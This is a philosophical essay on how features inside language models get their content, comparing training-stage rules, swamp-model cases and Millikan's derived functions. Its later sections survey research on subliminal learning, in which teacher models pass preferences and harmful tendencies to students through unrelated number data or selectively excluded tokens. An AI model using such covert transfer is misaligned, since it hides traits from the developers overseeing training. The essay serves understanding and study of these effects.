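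In a network, a researcher can run a more selective experiment by hiding a feature from one set of later weights and leaving it available to the rest. Suppose the average reward on accounting problems is 0.80 with the bracket feature intact and 0.62 without it. If hiding the feature only from the weights for arithmetic lowers the reward to 0.65, and hiding it only from the weights for punctuation lowers it to 0.77, most of the feature's contribution comes from its new use in arithmetic.

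A further experiment could test whether the later objective maintains the feature. The experimenter would slightly alter the weights that produce the feature, resume the later training, and see whether the feature recovers. A control run would show how much the feature recovers when the reward does not depend on it. Training might also build a replacement instead of repairing the damaged feature, in which case the objective selects for the feature's function but not for this particular feature.

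None of these measurements directly shows why the original training run kept the feature. As Schwartz stresses, a feature can contribute to success now without having been favoured by selection for that contribution. A researcher could edit a model by hand so that it had the same M as a trained model, even though no training had selected its feature for the new use. Establishing that training selected the feature for that use would require records from the run, such as saved weights and gradients that show the feature drifting and the updates pushing it back.

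The experiment by Chen and colleagues is an extreme case because their training could not have maintained any feature in the layers they froze. Removing one of those features might still sharply lower the adjusted model's performance. A defender of the recent-selection account would have to say that the feature got no new function from that training, even if the adjusted model needed it.

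## Which training stage fixes a feature's content

A language model typically goes through several stages of training with different standards of success. If a feature's content depends on what training selected the feature for, different stages may imply different contents for the same feature, so we need a rule for deciding which stages count.

### Five rules and one example

Suppose that a feature is active on widely asserted statements and on no others, and that we test it on 1,000 statements:

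| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Widely asserted (feature active)** | 800 | 100 |
| **Rarely asserted (feature inactive)** | 50 | 50 |

The feature is active on 100 falsehoods and inactive on 50 truths, so it makes 150 errors if it represents that a statement is true, but none if it represents that a statement is widely asserted.

Pretraining builds the feature because it helps the model predict text, in which people repeat popular falsehoods as well as popular truths. Next, human raters compare pairs of answers, one true and one false, and always prefer the true one. Finally, the model has to pick the true statement from such a pair, and a program checks its choice against a correct answer key. Both later stages only reroute the feature's readout, so the feature stays active on the same 900 statements.

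The later stages use pairs, which affects whether training favours the feature. If the model had to label statements one at a time, it could get 850 right either by always answering "true" or by following the feature, so rewarding correct labels would not favour using the feature. But when one true and one false statement are chosen at random, the feature is active only on the true one in 31% of cases and only on the false one in 4%. A model that follows the feature, and guesses when the feature doesn't separate the two statements, picks the true one 64% of the time. Rewarding truth therefore favours using the feature, even though it responds to popularity.

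Five rules for deciding the feature's content give these error counts:

| Rule | After pretraining | After rating by people | After checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first stage decides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The latest stage decides | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Every stage that maintained the feature counts | 0 | 0 and 150, or a combined count | 0 and 150, or a combined count |
| Each consumer has its own content | 0 | 0 for predicting text, 150 for choosing answers | 0 for predicting text, 150 for choosing answers |
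| Present use decides | 0 or 150 | 0 or 150 | 0 or 150 |

"The first stage" has to mean the first stage that selected the feature in question. If chat training added the feature, that stage is post-training, so two features of the same model may get their content from different stages. Under this rule, a feature also keeps its original content no matter how long later training preserves the feature for a new reason.

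The latest-stage rule should similarly be limited to stages in which the feature contributed to success. If the final run covered only arithmetic, for example, the feature for popular statements would play no part in it. Even a single stage can have two standards of success. Preference tuning usually combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier outputs. The feature can help keep the penalty low by tracking what people commonly write, and help earn the reward by tracking what is true. The latest stage would then support both interpretations of the feature's content.

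If every training stage that maintained the feature helps fix its content, the feature could have two separate contents or one that combines them. If the combined content is "true and widely asserted", the feature makes 100 errors, all on popular falsehoods. If it is "true or widely asserted", the feature makes 50, all on rare truths. Training did not apply either combination as a standard.

We can avoid this problem by giving each consumer its own content, as seemed best for the bracket feature. When the feature is active on a popular falsehood, it is then correct for the weights that predict what people write but mistaken for the weights that choose an answer. This rule differs from the previous one if post-training disconnects the old consumer. It would then keep only the count of 150, while a rule that counts every past stage would keep both.

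If a feature's content depends on how the model is currently used, the training stages don't matter. When someone uses the base model to answer factual questions, the feature counts as making 150 errors, even though no training has yet rewarded truth. It counts as making none when someone uses the final model to find out what people commonly say, despite two rounds of training that rewarded truth.

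### Two arguments for content about the world

Under the historical rules, a count of 150 requires that training can give a feature content about the world and not just about text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the vectors inside a language model can refer to things in the world, regardless of how people interpret the model's outputs, and argue that training can give them such content. The published version (2026) requires that an internal state have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information.

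They think language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote the training text. Most people have never had direct contact with enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because testimony connects them to it. In the same way, the training text connects a model to the things the writers encountered.

The second condition is harder to meet because a language model's immediate task is to predict tokens, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call its proximate function. They argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, which it serves by predicting tokens, and that some of these depend on the world. Their main argument concerns post-training. If judges rank pairs of answers only by factual accuracy and developers then apply direct preference optimisation, training raises the probability of accurate answers. It also favours internal states that help produce those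 answers by carrying information about the world, and so those states acquire the function of carrying it.

A state can have this function and still often fail to perform it, so the 150 errors in the example don't rule out that the feature represents truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider factual accuracy the clearest case but think ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness also involve the world, because whether an answer helps or harms someone depends on what happens outside the text. They suggest that supervised training on instructions might have a similar effect.

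Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from pretraining is more tentative. Each state of the world can be described in many ways. If a text contains 1,000 facts, each in 200 different phrasings, a model could memorise 200,000 sentences, or it could learn the 1,000 facts and the 200 ways of phrasing them. The second method needs far less storage and also lets the model predict combinations it has never seen. An ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store a token to which the model gives probability p, so lowering the model's prediction loss also shortens the compressed text. They argue that this favours internal states that track the hidden causes of the text.

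Coelho Mollo and Millière take the Othello model as evidence because editing the board position in its activations changed its predicted moves accordingly. But unlike most text, a game has fixed rules and a definite set of legal moves, so they limit the claim to domains where prediction provides the right kind of training signal.

The argument may not extend to truth in general, because the causes of a text include its writers' mistakes as well as the facts. In the example of popular falsehoods, a feature that tracked truth perfectly would predict which of the 1,000 statements people assert less accurately than the original feature does, getting 150 wrong. Efficient prediction might favour tracking both the facts and what people think, but it doesn't favour tracking truth alone.

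Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that examples in a prompt can set a temporary task that depends on the world. In one experiment they cite, a model had to learn to convert colour words such as "cyan" into numerical colour codes from a few examples. They argue that the model can then favour activations that help with the task, without changing its weights. If this counts as selection, a prompt can give an activation a function that no training stage gave it. But the activation disappears when the run ends, so this selection is weaker than the kind that preserves a feature through later training.

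### The task of the whole model

Iwan Williams separates the task of a whole model, which its training history determines, from the content of its parts. Pretraining reinforces outputs because they are probable, whether or not they are true. Human raters can penalise an answer because it is false. In Williams's view, a base model therefore has the task of producing probable text, while a model trained on their ratings can have the task of answering truthfully.

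He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people still write that it is Warsaw because the news takes time to spread, and nobody retrains the model. The base model still succeeds at its task when it answers "Warsaw", while the model tuned on ratings now fails with the same answer. In the example of 1,000 statements, "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" would move from the popular truths to the popular falsehoods. Although nothing inside the model had changed, the feature's error count would rise from 150 to 151 if the feature represents truth and stay at 0 if it represents assertion.

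A model's overall task doesn't settle what each feature represents. A base model might first represent the correct capital and then change its answer to imitate a writer who is bad at geography. Or it might go directly from a country's name to the city that people most often mention with it. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities in cases where facts and word statistics differ. For instance, people may mention Sydney with Australia more often than Canberra. The experimenter would alter the activations to match either the facts or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance on its own task more.

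The experimenter would switch the invented feature off for the 100 popular falsehoods and on for the 50 rare truths, so that it matched truth exactly. If this made the base model worse at predicting text, the feature's match with assertion would explain the model's earlier success. If it made the post-trained model's answers more accurate, the feature's match with truth would be the relevant one for choosing answers. The measure of success has to suit the model. Williams discusses researchers who disturbed two models' internal coordinates for cities and found that the models named the wrong countries more often. Both models had only been pretrained, so he thinks the researchers should have checked whether the answers became less probable as text rather than less accurate.

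### Grindrod's objection and the reply

Responding to the first version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either pretraining or post-training gives a model's internal states content about the world. To challenge the case for pretraining, he imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. A model trained on texts in this language could predict them well and write convincing new ones, so predicting tokens well doesn't require any relation to the world. But training on ordinary text might still favour such a relation, because that text has patterns that arise from events in the world, and a model might predict it better by tracking those events.

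Grindrod argues that it would be odd if post-training, a "relatively marginal procedure", made the difference between having content and lacking it. The question of whether language models mean anything arises because they perform impressively, and he credits that performance mainly to pretraining. GPT-3 already worked impressively as a chatbot before any fine-tuning, and it outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks. Fine-tuning, by contrast, had been available for some time.

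Grindrod proposes using theories of linguistic meaning, on which a model's words can be meaningful because they belong to a language people already use. This could explain how the word "Birmingham" in an answer refers to the city, but it wouldn't assign any content to the features that helped produce the word.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and content are separate. Simple organisms can have internal states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without any. Even if preference tuning adds little to a model's abilities, it can introduce a standard of correctness that depends on the world. This seems right as a reply to the objection as Grindrod states it, since impressive performance may make us ask which training stage fixed a model's content but doesn't show which one did. Grindrod's evidence is also dated. In a 2026 post on the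 Brains Blog, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

The reply is less secure if post-training only reroutes features, because it requires the later standard to apply to the feature itself and not just to the weights that read it. If the feature's producer is frozen, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, rewards for truth can select a new readout but not the feature. On a consumer-based theory, a new readout may be enough to give the feature new content. The two conditions in *The Vector Grounding Problem* are stricter, because they require a selection history that gives the feature itself the function of carrying the information.

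If the earlier weights could have changed but did not, the reply depends on why they stayed the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in their blog post that states which help a model give true answers "persist through this further training because they carry information" relevant to success. Their claim is about maintenance selection, but a feature can also persist for reasons unrelated to the standard applied in later training, such as rounding.

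The feature's unchanged triggers are some evidence against such selection. If rewards for truth were acting on the weights that produce the feature, we might expect it to become less active on popular falsehoods and more active on rare truths. Instead, it still responds to the same 900 statements, so it tracks truth no better than before. The triggers could also be unchanged because the run was too short, or because the model had no information with which to separate popular falsehoods from popular truths. Still, the closer a case is to pure rerouting, the less its triggers support the idea that the new standard selected the feature.

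### Identical weights with different histories

Theories on which content depends on history imply that two physically identical systems can differ in content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance creating an exact duplicate of him, the Swampman, with none of his history. Coelho Mollo and Millière construct two similar cases for language models.

In the first case, Swamp LLM, developers pretrain and post-train one model, then initialise a second with random weights that happen to match the trained model's exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the second model's internal states do not refer to anything, because nothing in the world helped cause them and no selection process gave them functions. The two models would give the same answer to every question, but the second model's answers would be correct or incorrect only by a standard that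 people applied to them.

In the second case, Lucky Pre-Training, a model goes through pretraining but not post-training, and by coincidence ends up with the same weights as a model that went through both. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the lucky model's states can have whatever content pretraining can provide, but lack any content that the other model's states owe to preference tuning.

Suppose that all three models have the feature for popular statements. In the two trained models, pretraining selected it for tracking assertion, and in the fully trained model, post-training also maintained it for its use in choosing true answers. The rules then give these error counts:

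| Rule | Fully trained model | Lucky model | Swamp model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first stage decides | 0 | 0 | No content |
| The latest stage decides | 150 | 0 | No content |
| Every stage that maintained the feature counts | 0 and 150, or a combined count | 0 | No content |
| Each consumer has its own content | 0 and 150 | 0 | No content |
| Present use decides, with all three answering factual questions | 150 | 150 | 150 |

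The swamp model's feature has no content, so it can be neither right nor wrong. In the lucky model, the weights that choose answers have the same values as in the fully trained model, but pretraining selected them only for predicting text, so they don't supply the second content under the historical version of the consumer rule.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the swamp model the functions it lacks. But its weights are already those of a fully trained model, so fine-tuning might have little to change. Suppose developers train it with checkable rewards on problems it always solves. These problems provide no training signal, so every weight stays the same. Either this run gives the features functions, or doing so requires a longer run that changes some weights. Anyone who accepts the first option has to explain how a run that changed no weights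 could have selected anything. Griffiths's proposal to count the selection that would have occurred if the model's answers had varied might explain this.

Models with identical weights are common because developers copy files. A copy is not a swamp model, since its weights came from the original's, and under a historical theory it can inherit the original's functions. But a researcher who has only a file of weights can't tell a copy from a swamp model, because probes, steering and patching would give the same results on both.

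This is awkward for one of the aims that Coelho Mollo and Millière set in their blog post. They want an account of content to help predict the effects of interventions, as well as to distinguish content from correlation, explain error and identify which states carry content. If two models have the same weights, a difference in their histories can't improve those predictions. But history can help explain why the fully trained model so often gives true answers, since its training rewarded truth. The lucky model gives the same answers only by accident.

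### Truth or human belief

The example assumed that raters never make mistakes. Suppose instead that they believe all 800 popular truths, 70 of the 100 popular falsehoods, 10 of the 50 rare truths, and none of the rare falsehoods. If the feature represents what the raters believe, it makes 40 errors, because it is active on the 30 popular falsehoods they reject and inactive on the 10 rare truths they accept. Under the latest-stage rule, the number of errors might then rise from 0 after pretraining to 40 after rating by people and 150 after checkable rewards.

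*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, defends a view of this kind. It argues that current models have trouble meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history. According to the paper, features in pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects representation towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. On this view, the invented feature first represents what people commonly assert and later what raters believe, but does not represent truth at either stage.

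The 70 popular falsehoods believed by raters support this view. If the feature represents truth, its activity on them is a mistake, but raters reward answers that rely on that activity, which directly reinforces the feature's use for popular falsehoods. Vervet monkeys also give false alarms, but their eagle call persists only because there is sometimes a real eagle.

A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the raters were trying to identify truths and that their beliefs are usually true. The feature would then represent truth by way of belief, as a frog's visual state might represent food by way of small, dark, moving things. This is the earlier problem of deciding which link in a causal chain a state represents, and ratings alone can't solve it. Suppose an experimenter made the feature match truth on statements the raters are wrong about. The model would give more accurate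 answers but earn lower ratings, so the result would favour truth as the feature's content if success is measured by accuracy, and the raters' beliefs if it is measured by ratings.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a model can have abilities relevant to the world, at least understanding, without representing the world. If so, a feature that represents human belief would not show that a model is incompetent. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest in their post that a model's contents may not match human concepts at all. A feature might represent some condition that matters for earning rewards but that people have no word for.

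*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) likewise holds that language models have access to the truth only through the people who provide their training text, ratings and prompts. Since people can alter all of these, nothing guarantees a reliable connection between a model and the world. But much of what we know about distant places or the past also comes from other people, who sometimes mislead us. A model's connection to the world may be good enough if people usually don't corrupt it.

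Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that the world plays a role in a model's history but denies that it plays the right one. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for feeding and escaping from predators. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, and their history is connected to the world through human raters. A frog that snaps at something inedible gets no food, whatever anyone believes about it, but a model is rewarded for repeating a falsehood that the raters believe.

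Checkable rewards weaken the contrast. If a model writes a program to sort a list, a test can run the program and check whether the list ends up in order. People chose the test, but no rater's belief affects the result. This would probably not be enough for Cojocariu, who regards grounding as something that organisms achieve in encounters with a world that matters to them. He also concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of language. The experiments on the 1,000 statements wouldn't meet this challenge. They can help decide whether the feature's content is truth, belief or assertion, but only on the assumption that it has content.

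### Content from present use

All of these arguments base content on a model's training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes basing it on what people want from the model instead. AI systems are artefacts, so human purposes may help determine what their parts are supposed to do. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text.

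One objection is that engineers can't intend a function for a feature they don't know about. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming those structures was the minerals' function because that is how they contributed to this purpose. Similarly, a feature has a deployment function if it contributes to what people use the model for, even if no one has discovered the feature.

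This allows for malfunction and misrepresentation, since a feature can fail to carry the information it is supposed to carry. According to the abstract, it also suits interpretability research better than a historical theory does. Researchers usually want to predict a model's failures and improve it for its current tasks, and the reasons training kept a feature may be irrelevant to that. A lucky or swamp model used as a question-answering system could fail its users in the same ways as a model with the usual training.

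But content would then vary with the user. If one person asks a model for facts while another uses the same model to study common opinion, the same feature may make 150 errors for the first and none for the second. Coelho Mollo and Millière would resist this consequence, because they want to know whether a model's states have content independently of how people interpret them. Deployment functions depend on people having some purpose for the model, though not on anyone's interpretation of a feature.

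The proposal also leaves open what the feature's function is, even when we know what people use the model for. In the case of concrete, the minerals' function was to form certain structures, and those structures served to resist seawater. Similarly, the feature's function in a question-answering system might be only to indicate that a statement is widely asserted, which helps the system because most such statements are true. The feature would then make no errors, and the 100 popular falsehoods would be failures of the system as a whole. The feature would make 150 errors only if its function were to indicate truth itself, which needs a separate argument.

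## Derived functions and models distilled from other models

According to historical theories of content, a model's own training sets the standard by which its features succeed or fail, but in distillation that standard comes from another model. Suppose a teacher's training gave one of its features the content "this approach is failing", and a student then learns to write like the teacher. The student may end up with a feature that has the same content, or with one that is only about what the teacher would write. To decide between these, we need an account of how one thing can get its function from another, such as the one Ruth Millikan gave in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984).

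### Functions that come from a producer

For Millikan, an item has the direct proper function of doing F if it descends by copying from earlier items that did F, and exists partly because they did. A new kind of item has no such ancestors, but it may still seem to have a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's solution is that a novel item can derive its function from the functions of the mechanism that produced it.

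Her example is a chameleon that changes colour to match whatever it is sitting on. (This is idealised, since real chameleons often change colour for other reasons, such as signalling to each other.) Suppose it sits on a blue and orange cushion and its skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern has no direct function because it has no ancestors. But the mechanism that rearranges the pigment does have ancestors, and it has a relational function, which is to give the skin the same colours as the surface beneath. On this cushion, the mechanism therefore has the adapted function of producing a blue and orange pattern. The pattern itself has the derived function of hiding the animal from predators, because that is what the mechanism is supposed to achieve by making patterns.

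A pattern can match the surface without hiding the chameleon. If the cushion is on a green lawn, the mechanism has done what it was adapted to do, but a hawk will still see the animal. If a faulty mechanism turns the skin purple, the purple pattern is still supposed to hide the animal, because the mechanism makes patterns for that purpose.

On Millikan's account, B copies A in some respect only if B is the way it is because A is, so that B would have differed in a corresponding way if A had differed. A photocopy meets this condition, since a different word in the original would have produced a different word in the copy. Two cars from the same assembly line don't copy each other, because they are alike only in being built to one design, and a dent in one doesn't change the other. Copying alone doesn't give something a function. A photocopier reproduces coffee stains as faithfully as words,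 but the stains do nothing that explains why people copy the page.

### What distillation copies

When developers duplicate a file of weights, every weight in the new file meets the copying condition. In distillation, the student receives only the teacher's outputs. These can take the form of the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token. If c is the text so far, and p_T(v | c) and p_S(v | c) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v, the loss at that position is

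L = Σᵥ p_T(v | c) log [p_T(v | c) / p_S(v | c)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions, which is zero only if they match. Its derivative with respect to the student's score for token v (the number the model converts into a probability) is the student's probability minus the teacher's, p_S(v | c) − p_T(v | c). If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, training raises the student's score for "yes", even if "yes" is the wrong answer.

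*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) mainly uses a variant in which the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities at each position. Its loss swaps p_S and p_T in the formula. This changes the weight given to each difference between the distributions, but the loss is still zero only when they match.

Alternatively, the student can learn from text that the teacher has written. The training method is then ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and the teacher's completion z, the loss, as *Subliminal Steering* (2026) sets it out, is

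L = −log p_S(z | x)

The text gives the student only one token at each position. But if the teacher samples tokens according to its own probabilities, the derivative averaged over many samples from the same context is again p_S(v | c) − p_T(v | c), so sampled text provides a noisier version of the same signal.

Neither loss contains the teacher's activations. Suppose an engineer rotates the activations at one of the teacher's layers and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate, as Cain did with small networks. The teacher's features now lie along different directions, but its probabilities are the same, so a student trained on those probabilities would end up with the same weights as before. By Millikan's condition, the student copies the teacher's probabilities but not the directions of the teacher's features.

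The inputs that trigger the teacher's features matter more. If a feature had been active on different inputs, the teacher's outputs would usually have differed, and the student would have learned something else. But the teacher's features affect the student only through those outputs, and the student may match them differently, for instance by using two features where the teacher has one.

### A teacher that is systematically wrong

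The student's features might get their contents in at least three ways. They might inherit them from the teacher's features. They might have the function of predicting the teacher, and so represent what it would write. Or they might get them from the student's own training, with distillation treated like any other stage. These accounts are hard to tell apart when the teacher is right, but they differ on what the features represent when the teacher makes mistakes.

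A year is a leap year if it is divisible by four, except that century years must be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. Suppose developers train a teacher model to identify leap years and check its answers against a calendar for 1901 to 2099. Every year in this range that is divisible by four is a leap year, so the teacher can rely on a feature that is active on exactly the years divisible by four. If training gives this feature the content "leap year", as a consumer-based theory would suggest, then its activity on 1900 is a mistake.

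The developers now distil the teacher into a student, using questions about every year from 1600 to 2400. The teacher answers yes for 201 of these years, of which 195 are leap years. The student learns to give the same answers and forms a feature active on the same 201 years. If the feature inherits the content "leap year", it makes six errors. It makes none if it represents either that the teacher answers yes or the condition that training rewarded the student for tracking, which here is divisibility by four.

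The last two answers come apart if the teacher departs from its usual rule. Suppose that an oddly worded question later makes the teacher say that 1988 was not a leap year, while the student's feature remains active:

| Content of the student's feature | 1996 (leap year; teacher says yes) | 1900 (not a leap year; teacher says yes) | 1988 (leap year; teacher says no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the teacher: "leap year" | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |
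| About the teacher: "the teacher says yes" | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| From the student's own training: "divisible by four" | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Anyone who gives the inheritance answer has to explain how the teacher's content reached the student. The student never had access to the teacher's feature, so it can't have copied the content directly. Distillation also reinforced the activity that would be mistaken under this answer. Whenever the student gave "yes" a low probability for 1900, the loss pushed it towards that wrong answer.

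Derived functions could also give the student's feature the content "leap year". Distillation has the relational function of producing a student whose outputs match those of a given teacher. The teacher corresponds to the cushion that the chameleon matches. If the analogy holds, the student's features derive their functions from what developers want to achieve by matching the teacher, just as the chameleon's pattern derives its function from hiding the animal. Developers usually distil a model to get a cheaper one that answers questions well. The feature's function would then be to help give correct answers, and its activity on 1900 would be a mistake, even though nothing passed from the teacher's feature to the student's.

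But this verdict depends on why the developers distilled the teacher. If they wanted to study the teacher's errors in a small model that reproduces them, the student's feature would be performing its function when it responds to 1900. The chameleon analogy also fits a single feature less well than a whole student, because the chameleon's pattern hides the animal by itself, whereas the feature is one of many parts that contribute to an answer. As with the feature for popular statements, its function within the student might only be to indicate divisibility by four.

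Predicting the teacher is a more plausible function for the student as a whole than for each of its features. The view that the features are about the teacher fits the loss best, since the loss measures only agreement with the teacher, but it implies too much when applied to every feature. Suppose the teacher answers French questions in French. A student's feature for French text helps match the teacher because the text is in French, so we don't need to say that the feature represents the teacher. If every student feature were about the teacher, then by the same reasoning every feature of a base model would be about the writers of its training text.

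The student's own training is therefore the best general guide, though anyone who thinks developers' purposes count can add derived functions. The results vary between students because distillation may be only part of a student's history. For example, a student whose pretraining included articles about the calendar may have had a feature that distinguished 1900 from 1904 before distillation. Students can start from the same weights as the teacher, from a separately pretrained model, or from random weights.

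### Students that share the teacher's starting weights

If the teacher and student come from the same pretrained model, both have that model's features before distillation begins. Distillation can still transfer changes that developers made only to the teacher, sometimes through data that seem unrelated to those changes.

Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE on the version published in *Nature* in 2026, describes the main experiment. The researchers made GPT-4.1 prefer owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a student model on those lists alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher model had no favourite. Students of teachers with harmful tendencies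 encouraged crime and violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The traits transferred mainly when teacher and student came from the same model.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why a shared start matters. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, for whatever inputs the distillation uses. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

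δ = η JᵀJΔ

The product of this change with the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

To this approximation, the student's step can't point away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. If Δ was itself a gradient step that lowered the teacher's loss on some task, then δ will also lower, or at least not raise, the student's loss on that task, although the student has never seen the task. The argument requires both models to have the same J. If they start from different weights, the same position in their lists of weights may belong to parts that do different things, and the product isn't guaranteed to be positive. This doesn't prove that transfer between different models is impossible. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, also caution that a single-step analysis doesn't describe the many steps of real training.

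Li's team studied a simple case in which a network has one set of outputs for classifying handwritten digits and another, the ghost outputs, with no task. The teacher learns from labelled digits, which also changes its ghost outputs because both sets read the same layers. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match its ghost outputs using only random noise as input, after which it classifies digits well above chance. The loss doesn't depend on the student's weights for reading out digits, so these keep their random initial values and all of the improvement must come from the layers below. This is the reverse of rerouting, because training changes the features and leaves the digit readout fixed.

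In language models, the transferred change may be much simpler. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, created teachers by giving a model an instruction such as "You love cats". For each teacher, they computed one vector from the average shift in activations that the instruction caused in the model, and another from the average shift that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers caused in the student. The two vectors became steadily more similar during training, but the similarity stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction.

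To test whether these vectors mattered, the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, and its student acquired almost none of the preference. Resetting a trained student's activations along its own vector to their original values removed more than half of the preference.

They also dropped the instruction and instead added vectors they chose, including random ones, to the teacher's activations. The student learned a shift similar to the added vector. This comes close to a direct test of Millikan's copying condition, because changing the vector in the teacher produced a corresponding change in the student's. The result is consistent with the example of the rotated teacher, which no longer shares the student's coordinates. The shared start apparently allows the numbers to specify a direction, which they don't do alone.

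However, a student can copy a direction without copying its content. The student learned even the random vectors, which presumably had no content. A preference also transferred only if the teacher's vector could already produce it in the original model. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never did, and students didn't acquire those preferences from the numbers. The direction for cats has its effect through later weights that teacher and student both took from the original model. If the direction means "cat" in both, their shared pretraining is the likely reason. The student copies only a shift along that direction from the teacher.

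It is less clear that the student acquires a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a test with a teacher that loves owls doesn't distinguish between a student that also comes to favour owls and one for which the concept has merely become more prominent. If the concept were only more prominent, we might expect the student to name owls as its least favourite animal more often too. Blank and colleagues remark that a student that has learned to prefer cats never gives "cat" as its least favourite, which suggests something closer to a preference.

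The distillation loss rewarded the student only for predicting numbers, so if distillation gave the shift towards owls any function, it was to help with that prediction. Naming owls as a favourite animal is a side effect. The inheritance answer is therefore weakest where the transfer seems most striking, because the student got the trait from its teacher, but nothing in the student's training selected the trait for the role it has in the teacher.

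### How far the effect depends on a shared start

Attempts to reproduce subliminal learning in publicly available models have had mixed results. *Subliminal Steering* reports that numbers from an instructed teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that the method failed for more complex traits, such as the opinion that AI is superior to humans. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, but it depended on the rank of the low-rank adapter they trained. A preference for eagles, for example, transferred weakly at rank 8 and strongly at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

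The effect also depended on the prompt. Nief's team trained one student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that identified the model as ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers contained "wolf". With a prompt that correctly identified it as Qwen, only 0.9% did. The student had learned a response to a particular context, which is much narrower than a general preference for wolves.

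Some of the findings conflict. Nief's team saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Blank's team did. Neither team saw transfer with full fine-tuning, but Tang and colleagues did in Pythia-160M, a much smaller base model. Tang's team also produced transfer with plain gradient descent, which Blank's team had found insufficient, but needed a much higher learning rate. So neither low-rank adapters nor a particular training algorithm is necessary for transfer, although both may make it easier to produce in larger models.

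Tang's team also tested how much teacher and student must have in common. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers, and trained control students on numbers from the original models. They then counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
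|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random start, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random start, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different random start and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

"Random start" here means the weights before pretraining. Only the pairs in the first row share a pretrained model, as GPT-4.1 and its students did. In every row, far more students beat all the controls than expected by chance. So transfer does not require a shared start, contrary to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must begin with the same weights. But a shared pretrained model made a large difference. The median gains leave out the runs that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate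 the typical transfer between different models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text.

When students learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than the numbers it generated, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. This transfer may be easier to explain, because a teacher that prefers bears can give a slightly higher probability to "bear" even in text that never mentions one. Tang and colleagues tested this by restricting the loss to the teacher's most likely tokens and excluding 43 tokens for animal names. Almost no transfer then remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one, though some remained when both models were the same. The evidence that starting from the same model helps transmit hidden changes therefore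 comes mainly from students trained on numbers.

A model can acquire such a preference without a teacher. In a preliminary research note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers. They estimated how learning to predict each number would affect a model's choice of favourite animal, then excluded from the loss the numbers that would push the model away from, for example, elephants. The trained model named elephants more readily. This preference wasn't copied from a teacher, but it might still have a derived function, because the researchers chose which numbers to exclude in order to produce it. So finding the same trait in two models isn't enough to show that one got it from the other, even when one was trained on the other's outputs.

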